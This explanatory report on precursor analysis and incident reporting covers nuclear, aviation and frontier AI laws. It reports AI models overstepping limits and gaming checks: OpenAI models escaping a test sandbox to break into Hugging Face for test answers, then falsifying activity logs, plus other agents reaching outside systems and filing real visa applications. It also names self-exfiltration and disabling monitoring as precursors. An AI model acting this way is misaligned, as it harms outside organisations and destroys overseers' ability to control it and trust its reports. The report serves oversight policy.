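The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page gives thresholds for the probability that an event would lead to core damage. An event generally counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, as an "important" precursor from one in 10,000, and as a "significant" one from one in 1,000. For events that start an accident sequence, some plants have a higher minimum, which screens out routine shutdowns. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 had a probability of 6 in a million, but the minimum there was 18 in a million, so the NRC did not count it.

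To estimate a disaster rate, analysts add up the probabilities and divide by the time observed:

estimated disasters per year = (sum of the conditional probabilities) ÷ (years observed)

Suppose an official has five years of reports from one jurisdiction, with no disasters but eleven precursors. Ten of them each had a 0.001 probability of leading to disaster, and one had a probability of 0.05. These probabilities add up to 0.06 over five years, for an estimated rate of 0.012 disasters a year, or about one every 83 years. Without the precursors, the official would know only that five years had passed without a disaster, and by the rule of three could rule out only rates above 0.6 disasters a year.

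But a single event accounts for five-sixths of this estimate. If another expert puts that event's probability of leading to disaster at 0.005, the estimate falls from 0.012 to 0.003 disasters a year. Dropping all ten smaller events would lower the original estimate only to 0.01. The official has more events to work with, but the estimate still depends mostly on a judgment about one of them.

The NRC's own data have the same problem. Analysts went through 165 reports from 2024, set aside 141 at the first screening and found nine precursors among the remaining 24 (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding about a generator failure for which the plant had filed no report. Over the ten years to 2024, the NRC identified 74 precursors, the fewest in any decade since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of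 outside power, account for about 65 percent of the total risk.

One of the NRC's stated aims for this analysis is to assess how well its own programmes work, which is close to what the official wants to do. Hunter finds no statistically significant increase in precursors over the decade and concludes that the NRC's oversight remains effective. The data seem too weak for that conclusion. When two events make up most of the total risk, the underlying danger could change a lot without producing a clear trend. A flat trend also doesn't show what would have happened under different oversight. Meanwhile, failures of emergency diesel generators produced 16 precursors in the last three years of the period, tying the programme's record.

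### Thirty times too high?

People have argued about the totals since the programme's first report, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory published in 1982. Its analysts screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, reviewed over 500 in detail and kept 169 as precursors. They estimated between 0.0017 and 0.0045 severe core damage accidents per reactor-year, or one every 220 to 590 reactor-years. Purple (1982), in *Board Notification*, told the NRC's licensing boards that this rate was much higher than past studies had found, but that changes the NRC had since required should deal with about 85 percent of the risk.

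*Interim Research Information Letter 136 for the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (Minogue, 1983) reports that the nuclear industry's safety institute considered the estimate 30 times too high. The institute argued that the analysts had given operators too little credit for their ability to improvise, and its own calculation allowed for the repairs that followed past accidents. It also extended the period into 1982 without adding any precursors from the extra years, which would lower the estimate however dangerous the reactors were. After reading the reviews, the Oak Ridge team reduced its estimate only slightly, to between 0.0013 and 0.0035.

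Three events had dominated the original estimate: Three Mile Island itself, a cable fire at Browns Ferry in 1975, and an incident at Rancho Seco in 1978 in which a dropped light bulb caused the control room to lose many of its instruments. A preliminary analysis of 1980 and 1981 gave only about 0.00025 accidents per reactor-year. Minogue called this a possible sign of a downward trend, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents* could not conclude that all the decreases were statistically significant. Minogue also noted that without the three events, the data from the 1970s were consistent with a rate of about 0.0003. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the absence of those events, so it does not prove that the rules introduced after Three Mile Island worked.

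Minogue thought the method was most reliable for picking out the most serious events and least reliable for estimating how often cores would be damaged. The further analysts trace a sequence of events towards disaster, the more they rely on calculation instead of observation.

Even the ranking of near misses depends on how analysts model the barriers. Minogue's memo lists the 52 most significant precursors of 1969 to 1979, apparently in order of severity, and the 1977 event at Davis-Besse comes 44th. Analysts made this list after Three Mile Island, when they knew where such an event could lead. Operators at Three Mile Island turned a stuck valve into a disaster by actively doing the wrong thing, which risk models of the time, as Minogue acknowledges, could not properly represent. That may be one reason the Davis-Besse event ranked so low.

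### Do near misses and disasters have the same causes?

Precursor analysts check that each event lies on a path to the disaster they worry about. Many safety managers skip this step and count all minor events together. The practice owes much to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He claimed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many people took this to mean that reducing the number of accidents without injury would also reduce the number of major injuries.

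Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele object that nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his original records are missing. Others have found different ratios in different kinds of work. But even a correct ratio would not show that minor and major accidents have the same causes. A factory might have 300 slips for every explosion, but non-slip floors would not prevent explosions.

A mixed count can therefore mislead an official badly. Suppose that 285 of every 300 AI near misses have causes that could never lead to a disaster. If a rule halves those 285 but does nothing about the other 15, the total falls from 300 to about 158. That looks like a great success, but the risk of disaster has not changed.

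Wright and van der Schaaf tested the common-cause assumption in 2004 with incident reports from British railways. They sorted the causes into 21 types and compared how often each type appeared in near misses, in incidents that caused damage, and in incidents that injured or killed someone. The proportions differed significantly for only three types, which they described as qualified support for the assumption. The assumption is plausible for railways, where the same error, such as passing a red signal, may cause a collision or no harm at all. Still, a comparison that includes few serious accidents can easily miss real differences in their causes.

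The Deepwater Horizon disaster shows how the assumption can fail. On April 20, 2010, a blowout (an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas from a well) destroyed this drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. Managers were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. That record showed the crew was good at avoiding falls and dropped tools. The blowout had other causes, including a failed cement seal, a pressure test that the crew misread and a blowout preventer that did not seal the well.

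A better set of near misses would have included unexpected flows of gas into wells, strange pressure readings and faults in blowout preventers. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics now publishes an annual report on equipment of this kind as one of its *Precursor Safety Data Publications*.

The railway study's findings are consistent with what happened on the oil rig. Near misses can stand in for disasters when a bit more bad luck would have turned one into the other, which is not true of sprained ankles and blowouts.

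### Which AI events could serve as precursors

For AI, the same test excludes most of what goes wrong. Chatbots often invent facts or give rude answers, but nobody has shown that these failures share causes with the disasters that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent. More useful precursors would be events in which some of the barriers to a severe failure had already given way:

| Path to disaster | Possible precursor | Barriers that remain |
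|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a biological weapon with a model's help | A model gives usable instructions to a person who intends harm | Difficulty of buying materials, lack of laboratory skill, police |
| A model escapes its developer's control | An AI agent disables its monitoring or copies itself to an outside computer | Other monitoring, limits on access, the ability to shut it down |
| Criminals steal a powerful model | An intruder reaches the servers that store it | Encryption, limits on outgoing data, detection of the intruder |

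California's reporting law already covers one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, even if no harm results. But Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, although mature high-risk industries routinely track theirs.

Even with good reports, nobody could calculate probabilities for these events as the NRC does for reactors. The NRC has a model of each plant, long experience of how often pumps and generators fail, and a single, well-defined outcome to prevent. AI could cause several kinds of disaster, and experts don't agree on what steps lead to each one or what barriers would stop it. Many of the barriers also have to stop people who adapt. A thief who fails to get past one defence can look for a way around it, so how often the defence failed in the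 past may be a poor guide to how often it will fail in future.

Moderate disagreements about how likely each barrier is to fail produce large disagreements about the probability of disaster. If one expert thinks that each of three remaining barriers would fail one time in ten, the probability of disaster is 0.001. An expert who thinks that each would fail three times in ten gets 0.027, which is 27 times as high. Both calculations assume that the barriers fail independently. If developers use copies of the same model to monitor each other, a single weakness could make all three barriers fail at once. If the probability of that weakness is 0.1, the probability of disaster is also 0.1.

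Studying precursors can be useful even when the probabilities are unreliable. Minogue writes that the NRC's programme also aims to find paths to disaster that existing risk models have missed. The Rancho Seco incident arguably revealed a new class of accident, in which a reactor cools too fast. An AI regulator could record which barriers failed and which held in each serious event, and look for paths that nobody had considered.

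### Classifying incidents without relying on raw counts

Most public data on AI incidents come from databases of news reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count from such a database mixes how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. If harms double while use triples, for example, the harm per use falls by a third.

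They propose starting with a precise question in a fixed form that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. Analysts then estimate how harm and use have each changed between two periods, and put the result in one of five categories:

| Category | Harm per use | Amount of use |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or steady |
| Mitigating | Falling or steady | Rising |
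| Concentrating | Rising or steady | Falling |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or steady |
| Unclassifiable | Too uncertain | Or too uncertain |

Mengesha and colleagues tried this on conversations in which US users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. The public AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each about one person. It had 12 for 2025, which the researchers judged to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 were about individual people, so nearly all of the increase in cases must come from a few entries that each cover many conversations. The number of entries rose sixfold and the estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold, but neither increase measures how much more dangerous the chatbots had become.

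Under this method, analysts do not classify a harm if expert estimates of it differ by more than a factor of 100. Many severe AI failures would probably go unclassified. Estimates in the three-barrier example above already span a factor of 100, from 0.001 to 0.1.

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that expert panels assign each type of incident to one of six phases, much as health agencies describe the stages of an epidemic. The phases are "no evidenced occurrence", rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic with effective controls, endemic without effective controls, and rare because controls work.

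The researchers tested a statistical version on 75 self-driving car incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, and compared it with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such cars. The news-based data had an average reporting delay of 170 days, and 57 percent of months had no incidents. The researchers judged statistical models alone inadequate for assigning phases, and recommend them only as an aid to the experts. Relying on experts makes the result depend on who sits on the panel, but a statistical model's assumptions involve judgment too.

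Both proposals suit harms that already happen regularly. A disaster that has never occurred would stay in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase whether or not a rule was working, and Abraham and colleagues warn that this phase may only reflect poor detection. Neither method weights events by how close they came to disaster. An official could apply them to precursors instead, by choosing a few types such as those in the table above, counting each type separately and dividing each count by a measure of how much people use the models. Combining the counts into one disaster rate would require knowing how likely each type of precursor is to lead to disaster, which nobody can yet estimate well.

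## Getting companies to report failures that did little harm

Officials can count near misses only if someone reports them. A disaster has witnesses, but when an AI failure hurts nobody, the company whose model failed may be the only one that knows about it, and may see little to gain from reporting it.

Aviation had this problem in the 1970s. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

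### How aviation collects near misses

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots did not want to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA began receiving the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has worked this way since.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can voluntarily report anything they think made flying less safe, whether or not it did any harm. Separate federal rules require airlines to notify accident investigators immediately of accidents and some serious incidents. The threshold for voluntary reports is deliberately low so that they include problems those rules don't cover.

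NASA can't punish anyone in aviation, so reporting to it is safer than reporting to the FAA. The reports are confidential, but reporters give their names so that NASA's analysts can call them with questions. NASA then removes the names and returns the identifying part of the form to the reporter, who can use it to prove they filed.

Someone who files within ten days also gets limited immunity. The FAA will not fine them or suspend their licence for unintentionally breaking a rule, provided that the FAA has not found them in violation during the previous five years. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases where the person was unqualified. The FAA can still record the violation and investigate using other evidence, but it can't use the report itself to punish the reporter.

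NASA removes names from the reports and publishes them in a searchable database. It also summarizes some of them in a monthly bulletin and sends alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them. It has received more than two million reports since 1976, including about 100,000 a year in recent years.

Near-miss reports are useful for learning what goes wrong, but not how often, because nobody knows what share of near misses people report or whether that share changes from year to year.

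### Why a rising count can be good news

The organizational researcher Michal Tamuz studied the effect of computer surveillance on air safety reporting in the 1980s. She found that surveillance and penalties change what people report, so a rising number of reports can mean better reporting instead of more danger.

Suppose, for example, that a licence suspension would cost a pilot $10,000 in lost pay. If the FAA has a 1 percent chance of discovering the pilot's mistake on its own, immunity for reporting it is worth $100 to the pilot, who may not bother to fill in a form. If a new computer system raises that chance to 50 percent, immunity is worth $5,000, and many more pilots will report even if they make the same number of mistakes as before.

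The number of reports is the number of near misses multiplied by the share that people report, and a new rule can change both:

| Situation | Near misses | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| The rule halves near misses and protects those who report | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| The rule prevents nothing and punishes those who report | 200 | 5% | 10 |

An official who looked only at the last column would repeal the good rule and keep the bad one.

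To estimate the share reported, the official needs a second source that finds near misses independently. Suppose that companies report 40 near misses in a year, and that auditors who search a sample of the companies' activity logs find 30, of which 12 were among those reported. The companies therefore reported about 12 in 30, or 40 percent, and the estimated total is

total near misses ≈ (company reports × auditors' finds) ÷ number in both = (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

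Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The method assumes that an event's appearance in one source doesn't change its chance of appearing in the other. If companies and auditors both tend to notice the most conspicuous failures, the true total will be higher than 100. The estimate would still be more useful than the raw count.

### What the state laws require companies to report

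The American frontier AI laws have a much higher threshold than the aviation system. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require reports of "critical safety incidents", and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that the three laws define the term identically. It covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
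2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

Catastrophic risk here means, roughly, the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

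The first three kinds require actual harm, so the laws miss most of the precursors an official would want to count:

| Event that injures nobody | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|
| A model gives usable weapon instructions to someone who intends harm | No |
| An intruder steals a powerful model | No |
| An AI agent disables its monitoring | Only if the event meets every condition of the fourth kind |

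This threshold is strange because if a model helped kill 50 people, the government would probably hear about it without a reporting law. Arnold and Llerena make the same point, and add that a developer often can't tell whether an event involved deception or increased risk until someone has investigated it. The law therefore requires companies to know the answer before they file the report that would start the investigation.

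California's 15-day deadline shortens to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent threat, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that is slow to notice its failures can still meet the deadline. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. That could meet a 15-day deadline that starts at discovery, although the police complained of a delay of about two months.

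According to Arnold and Llerena, the laws require companies to report little more than the date and a brief summary of the event. To estimate how close the event came to disaster, an official would also need to know which safeguards failed, which ones worked, and how long the company took to notice.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an incident tested these clauses. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download, announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that the attack had come from its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing internally how well the models could hack. The models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without any human telling them to.

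Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The public therefore first heard of it from the victim. A similar intrusion into a company with weaker security might have stayed secret if the developer had chosen not to disclose it.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives California's reports, said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the break-in was not one of the first three kinds of incident.

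The fourth kind is harder to dismiss. Arnold and Llerena go through its conditions:

- **Did the models deceive their developer?** They got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But one could also say that they used every available means to complete a task. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **Did it happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour?** Arguably yes. OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking in a controlled setting, and as far as Arnold and Llerena know, it did not plan for an attack on a real company. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the actual wording is narrower than that.
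- **Did it demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk?** This is the hardest condition to meet, because an intrusion that did limited financial damage and injured nobody is a long way from mass casualties.

They conclude that the law arguably did not require a report. The case that it did has since become stronger, because outside investigators reported in late August that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, which looks much more like deception. It is still doubtful that the break-in met the third condition, although SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks that an AI model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The break-in was the type of event this definition describes, but on too small a scale, so it can fairly be called a near miss.

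SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, would have required companies to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if they had not yet caused any. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but after the break-in it called for a stronger SB 53.

The day before OpenAI took responsibility for the break-in, it disclosed that a different unreleased model had left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own agents had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident from May in which agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

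An official could easily misread the record such a law produces. If California received no critical incident reports in 2026, the year might have been very safe, companies might have ignored the law, or many incidents might have fallen below the threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

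### Mandatory and voluntary reporting elsewhere

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) surveyed the European Union and 19 countries that host no frontier developer, and found no binding duty to report a near miss in any of them. The survey did not cover the United States or China.

Even rules for reporting serious harm are rare in these places. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that require or recommend incident reporting. They argue that a duty is enforceable only if it specifies a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Nineteen of the 27 provisions specify no consequence. Eight countries, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, have no reporting duty at all. Outside the EU, no developer in the survey has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents.

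Some countries collect reports of AI incidents through channels they built for other problems, such as data breaches or financial crime. This is quick to set up, but the original rules for what must be reported still apply. An AI failure that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may therefore not count as an incident.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay" or face fines. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets the deadlines. These range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, according to GovAI's *Improving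 Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara.

The code also defines near misses, but it does not require developers to file incident reports about them. A developer has to act only if it has reasonable grounds to think that a near miss seriously undermines its case for the model's safety, and it then updates its safety framework or its report on the model. The regulator may therefore learn about a near miss only from a revised document, and may not learn about it at all if the developer considers it unimportant.

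South Korea's guidelines for financial companies are simpler. They call for companies to report immediately if an AI incident that could threaten the financial system has happened or may happen. Companies don't have to judge whether their earlier safety case still holds. But the guidelines are voluntary, cover only the financial sector, and set no fixed deadline or penalty.

| Rule | Binding? | Events that did no harm | Deadline |
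|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Some deception by models | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | Yes | Same as California | 72 hours in New York |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act is, the code is not | Only through updates to safety documents | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| South Korea, financial companies | No | Incidents that may happen | "Immediately" |

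The US federal government has gone further in its stated requirements. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, the model found the real one. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the incident prompted the first action of the White House's AI task force. The task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and soon afterwards three federal agencies published voluntary guidance.

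According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator had set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. A control near miss falls short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Actions that come mainly from an outside attacker's instructions don't count, which usefully separates misbehavior by models from misuse by people.

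This definition would fit the Hugging Face break-in much better than SB 53's does, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model intended to deceive. The guidance is voluntary, though. Aviation also relies on voluntary reports, but it has hundreds of thousands of potential reporters, so if one pilot doesn't report a bad approach, another may report the same problem the next week. AI has only a handful of frontier developers, so if one doesn't take part, the official loses a large share of the record.

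Cooperating can also put companies at a disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. A minimum reporting requirement would at least expose every developer to the same scrutiny.

### Who receives the reports and what happens next

Under the bill's text, California's reports go to an emergency management office, while the state attorney general is responsible for the law's fines. This resembles the aviation model, but the separation is weaker because both offices belong to the same state government, and California has not promised that the attorney general won't use a company's report against it. When OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the break-in, the attorney general announced an investigation. The investigation may well be justified, but it could make other companies less willing to disclose failures.

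Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal where members of the public, as well as developers, can file reports. This gives the official the beginnings of a second source for estimating how much companies leave out. Victims like Hugging Face could use it, and so could outside testers. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned actions during ten evaluation runs.

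Some reports may eventually go to the federal government instead of California. SB 53 lets the state's emergency office accept a federal law or guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent, even if they don't require reports to the state. Companies would avoid filing twice, but California would depend on federal agencies to share the reports they receive.

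Sharing reports matters because the same failure can appear at several companies. NASA can see that crews from two airlines have misread the same approach, which nobody could notice before Flight 514 crashed. Schwab and colleagues found no law or guideline that requires anyone to combine reports across AI developers. Arnold and Llerena note that some American state laws even restrict what officials may pass on from companies' assessments of their internal models. A regulator in Illinois could therefore learn of a dangerous pattern and be unable to tell the federal agencies best placed to act on it.

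Protection from punishment is the least developed part of the AI rules. India is the only jurisdiction in the survey that has deliberately separated reporting from penalties, in guidelines for a national incident database. GovAI recommends testing safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. The US task force was initially stricter, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software vendor's website, is correct, by mid-November the task force was urging federal agencies to limit reporting companies' liability for 12 months.

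Aviation's immunity would need some changes to work for companies. It protects individuals from losing their livelihoods over honest mistakes, and its five-year condition means that repeat offenders can't count on it. A large developer runs so many agents that it will have repeated incidents, so a similar condition would exclude it almost at once. But unconditional immunity would let a company run careless tests and escape punishment by reporting the results. A reasonable compromise would bar regulators from using the report itself as grounds for a fine, but let them punish recklessness they can prove with other evidence. Victims such as Hugging Face should still be able to sue.

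SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the emergency office must publish an annual summary of anonymized and combined information, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. There are so few frontier developers that even an anonymous description may reveal which company it concerns. But a summary that gives only totals would be nearly useless to an official in another state, who needs to know which safeguards failed. Publishing individual accounts without names, as NASA does, would be much more informative. Publication could perhaps be delayed to give the company time to fix the weakness.

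### How California responded

On September 18, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to propose changes to the law. The proposals should include adding "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack" to the definition of a critical safety incident, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026). The agencies had until November 16, according to *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost.

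The resulting recommendations, published on November 18, include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and power for the state to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They do not change the law by themselves. Until the legislature amends the definition, developers would again be unsure whether to report a break-in like the one in July.

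Adding the words "loss of control" might not do much to clarify which events companies must report. Arnold and Llerena warn that loss of control, like deception, is hard to define and prove, and that it arguably doesn't describe cases like the Hugging Face break-in. They would prefer to require a report when an event is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks, for instance because it was unexpected or because a safeguard failed. That test fits the purpose of reporting better, but a company can't easily tell what would surprise a regulator. A list of concrete events, such as an agent reaching an outside system without permission, would be easier to apply, and the broader test could supplement it. Arnold and Llerena also want regulators to have the power to revise the criteria as they learn, so that companies can stop reporting events that everyone already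 understands.

GovAI recommends that reporting duties also cover training, evaluation and internal use, because companies usually have access to their most capable models before anyone else does and sometimes run them with fewer safeguards. The break-in, for example, involved an unreleased model in an internal test. The California Legislature's findings in *California SB 53* (2025), however, describe incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts", meaning what happens after a model's release. SB 53 does already require large developers to send the state periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but summaries of what a company thinks could happen are a poor substitute for reports of actual events.

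### The case against wider duties

Every report takes time that engineers could spend fixing the problem. This is a weak objection to a wider reporting duty under the current laws, because a date and a short summary take little time to write. It would be stronger if regulators demanded a full investigation of every near miss. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the event, with periodic reports for less urgent matters.

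Litigation is a more serious worry. Hoefer notes that a useful report may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. A company's lawyers may respond by making each report as short and vague as the law permits. Confidentiality and limited immunity can reduce this incentive but probably not eliminate it, since the company must also consider its customers and investors. Outside auditors would help, because a company has less reason to hide something that others are likely to find.

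A low threshold could also bring in more reports than the regulator can read. If NASA's analysts spent 15 minutes on each of 100,000 reports a year, a first reading would take 25,000 hours, or the work of about 14 full-time staff. A national agency could hire that many people, but AI agents act far more often than pilots fly, and a developer's automatic monitoring might flag thousands of trivial events a day. A developer could hide a serious failure among them. Regulators could ask for individual reports only when an agent affects an outside system or defeats a major safeguard, and accept monthly totals for the rest.

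The strongest objection to reporting duties is that they could make companies test less. A developer that looks harder for dangerous behaviour will find more of it. Suppose one company runs 1,000 demanding tests and reports 20 near misses, while another runs 50 and reports one. Both have near misses in 2 percent of tests, but the headlines will be about the first company. If reporting also leads to punishment, the easiest way for a company to comply is to stop looking for dangerous behaviour.

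This is a good reason to exempt dangerous behaviour that a test is designed to bring out, as long as the behaviour stays inside the test. A test of hacking ability should produce hacking, and nobody needs a report each time it does. But the exemption should end once a model reaches someone else's systems, because the developer did not plan for that and the harm to outsiders is the same with or without a test.

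To address the incentive problem, Arnold and Llerena propose requiring a minimum level of testing, so that companies can't avoid reporting failures by looking for them less carefully, and allowing companies to combine and anonymize some results. Regulators should also collect the number and difficulty of the tests, because failure counts are hard to interpret without them, just as crash counts are hard to interpret without mileage. Difficulty is hard to measure, so a company could still make its tests slightly easier each year without anyone noticing.

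## Reading a near miss as a warning or as a success

When a company reports a near miss, an official has to decide whether the report is good or bad news. At Davis-Besse in 1977, a valve stuck open and the operators misread their instruments, which is alarming. But they closed a backup valve in time, and the reactor survived.

Both readings are partly right. A near miss shows that a dangerous situation arose, so the official should expect more such situations. It may also show that a safeguard worked, so the official should trust that safeguard a little more. A short calculation shows which effect is larger.

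Suppose the official expects one dangerous event a year, with a 10 percent chance that the safeguard fails each time. Suppose also that half of the safeguard's failures do no harm, purely by luck. The expected number of disasters is then 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 a year, the rate in the running example. If the official's belief about dangerous events is worth two years of observation, and the belief about the safeguard is worth ten events, the weighted average from Meseguer's model gives these new estimates after one more year:

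| What happened during the year | Dangerous events per year | Chance that the safeguard fails | Disasters per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 10% | 0.033 |
| One event, and the safeguard held | 1.00 | 9.1% | 0.045 |
| Four events, and the safeguard held every time | 2.00 | 7.1% | 0.071 |
| One event, the safeguard failed, and luck prevented harm | 1.00 | 18.2% | 0.091 |

A year with one event that the safeguard stopped is slightly reassuring, but less so than a year with no events. A year with four such events should worry the official, even though the safeguard held every time. The lucky escape nearly doubles the official's estimate of the risk. Nobody was hurt in any of these years, so an official who looked only at harm would treat them all alike.

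### Judging decisions by how they turned out

People tend to look only at whether harm occurred. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Each participant read that the manager's decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss, or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different. Chance separates a near miss from a failure, so the ratings partly reflected the manager's luck.

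A manager who takes a gamble and avoids disaster has little reason to change, and may even get promoted. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review of research on how organizations learn, notes that promotion for good results makes executives overestimate how well they can control risks.

Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. In one experiment, students managed a simulated Mars rover for pay and could look up estimates of wheel damage. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also got a paragraph about earlier near misses. In these studies, people with near-miss information chose riskier options.

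Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer after a near miss without necessarily thinking that failure had become less probable. They had also considered whether these participants were updating their estimates like good Bayesians, because a near miss is an occasion on which disaster did not happen. If people can feel safer without changing their estimate, giving a nervous or complacent committee the correct probability may not change how it feels about the risk.

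The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes near misses seen as disasters that did not occur from those seen as disasters that almost happened. Suppose a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city. Residents will probably prepare less for the next one if they think "we were fine" and more if they think "we were nearly hit." Dillon's later article, *Close encounters*, calls these two kinds "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses.

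Tinsley and colleagues found this pattern in decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. It held for people with different levels of expertise, so it may also affect experienced regulators.

In a further experiment, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) compared people who knew of no earlier near miss with people who had read about a harmless one or about one with obvious bad effects. Those who had read about the harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves from a hurricane than the other two groups. They had the same general appetite for risk as the others but were more optimistic. Mentioning the bad effects seems to have removed this false comfort.

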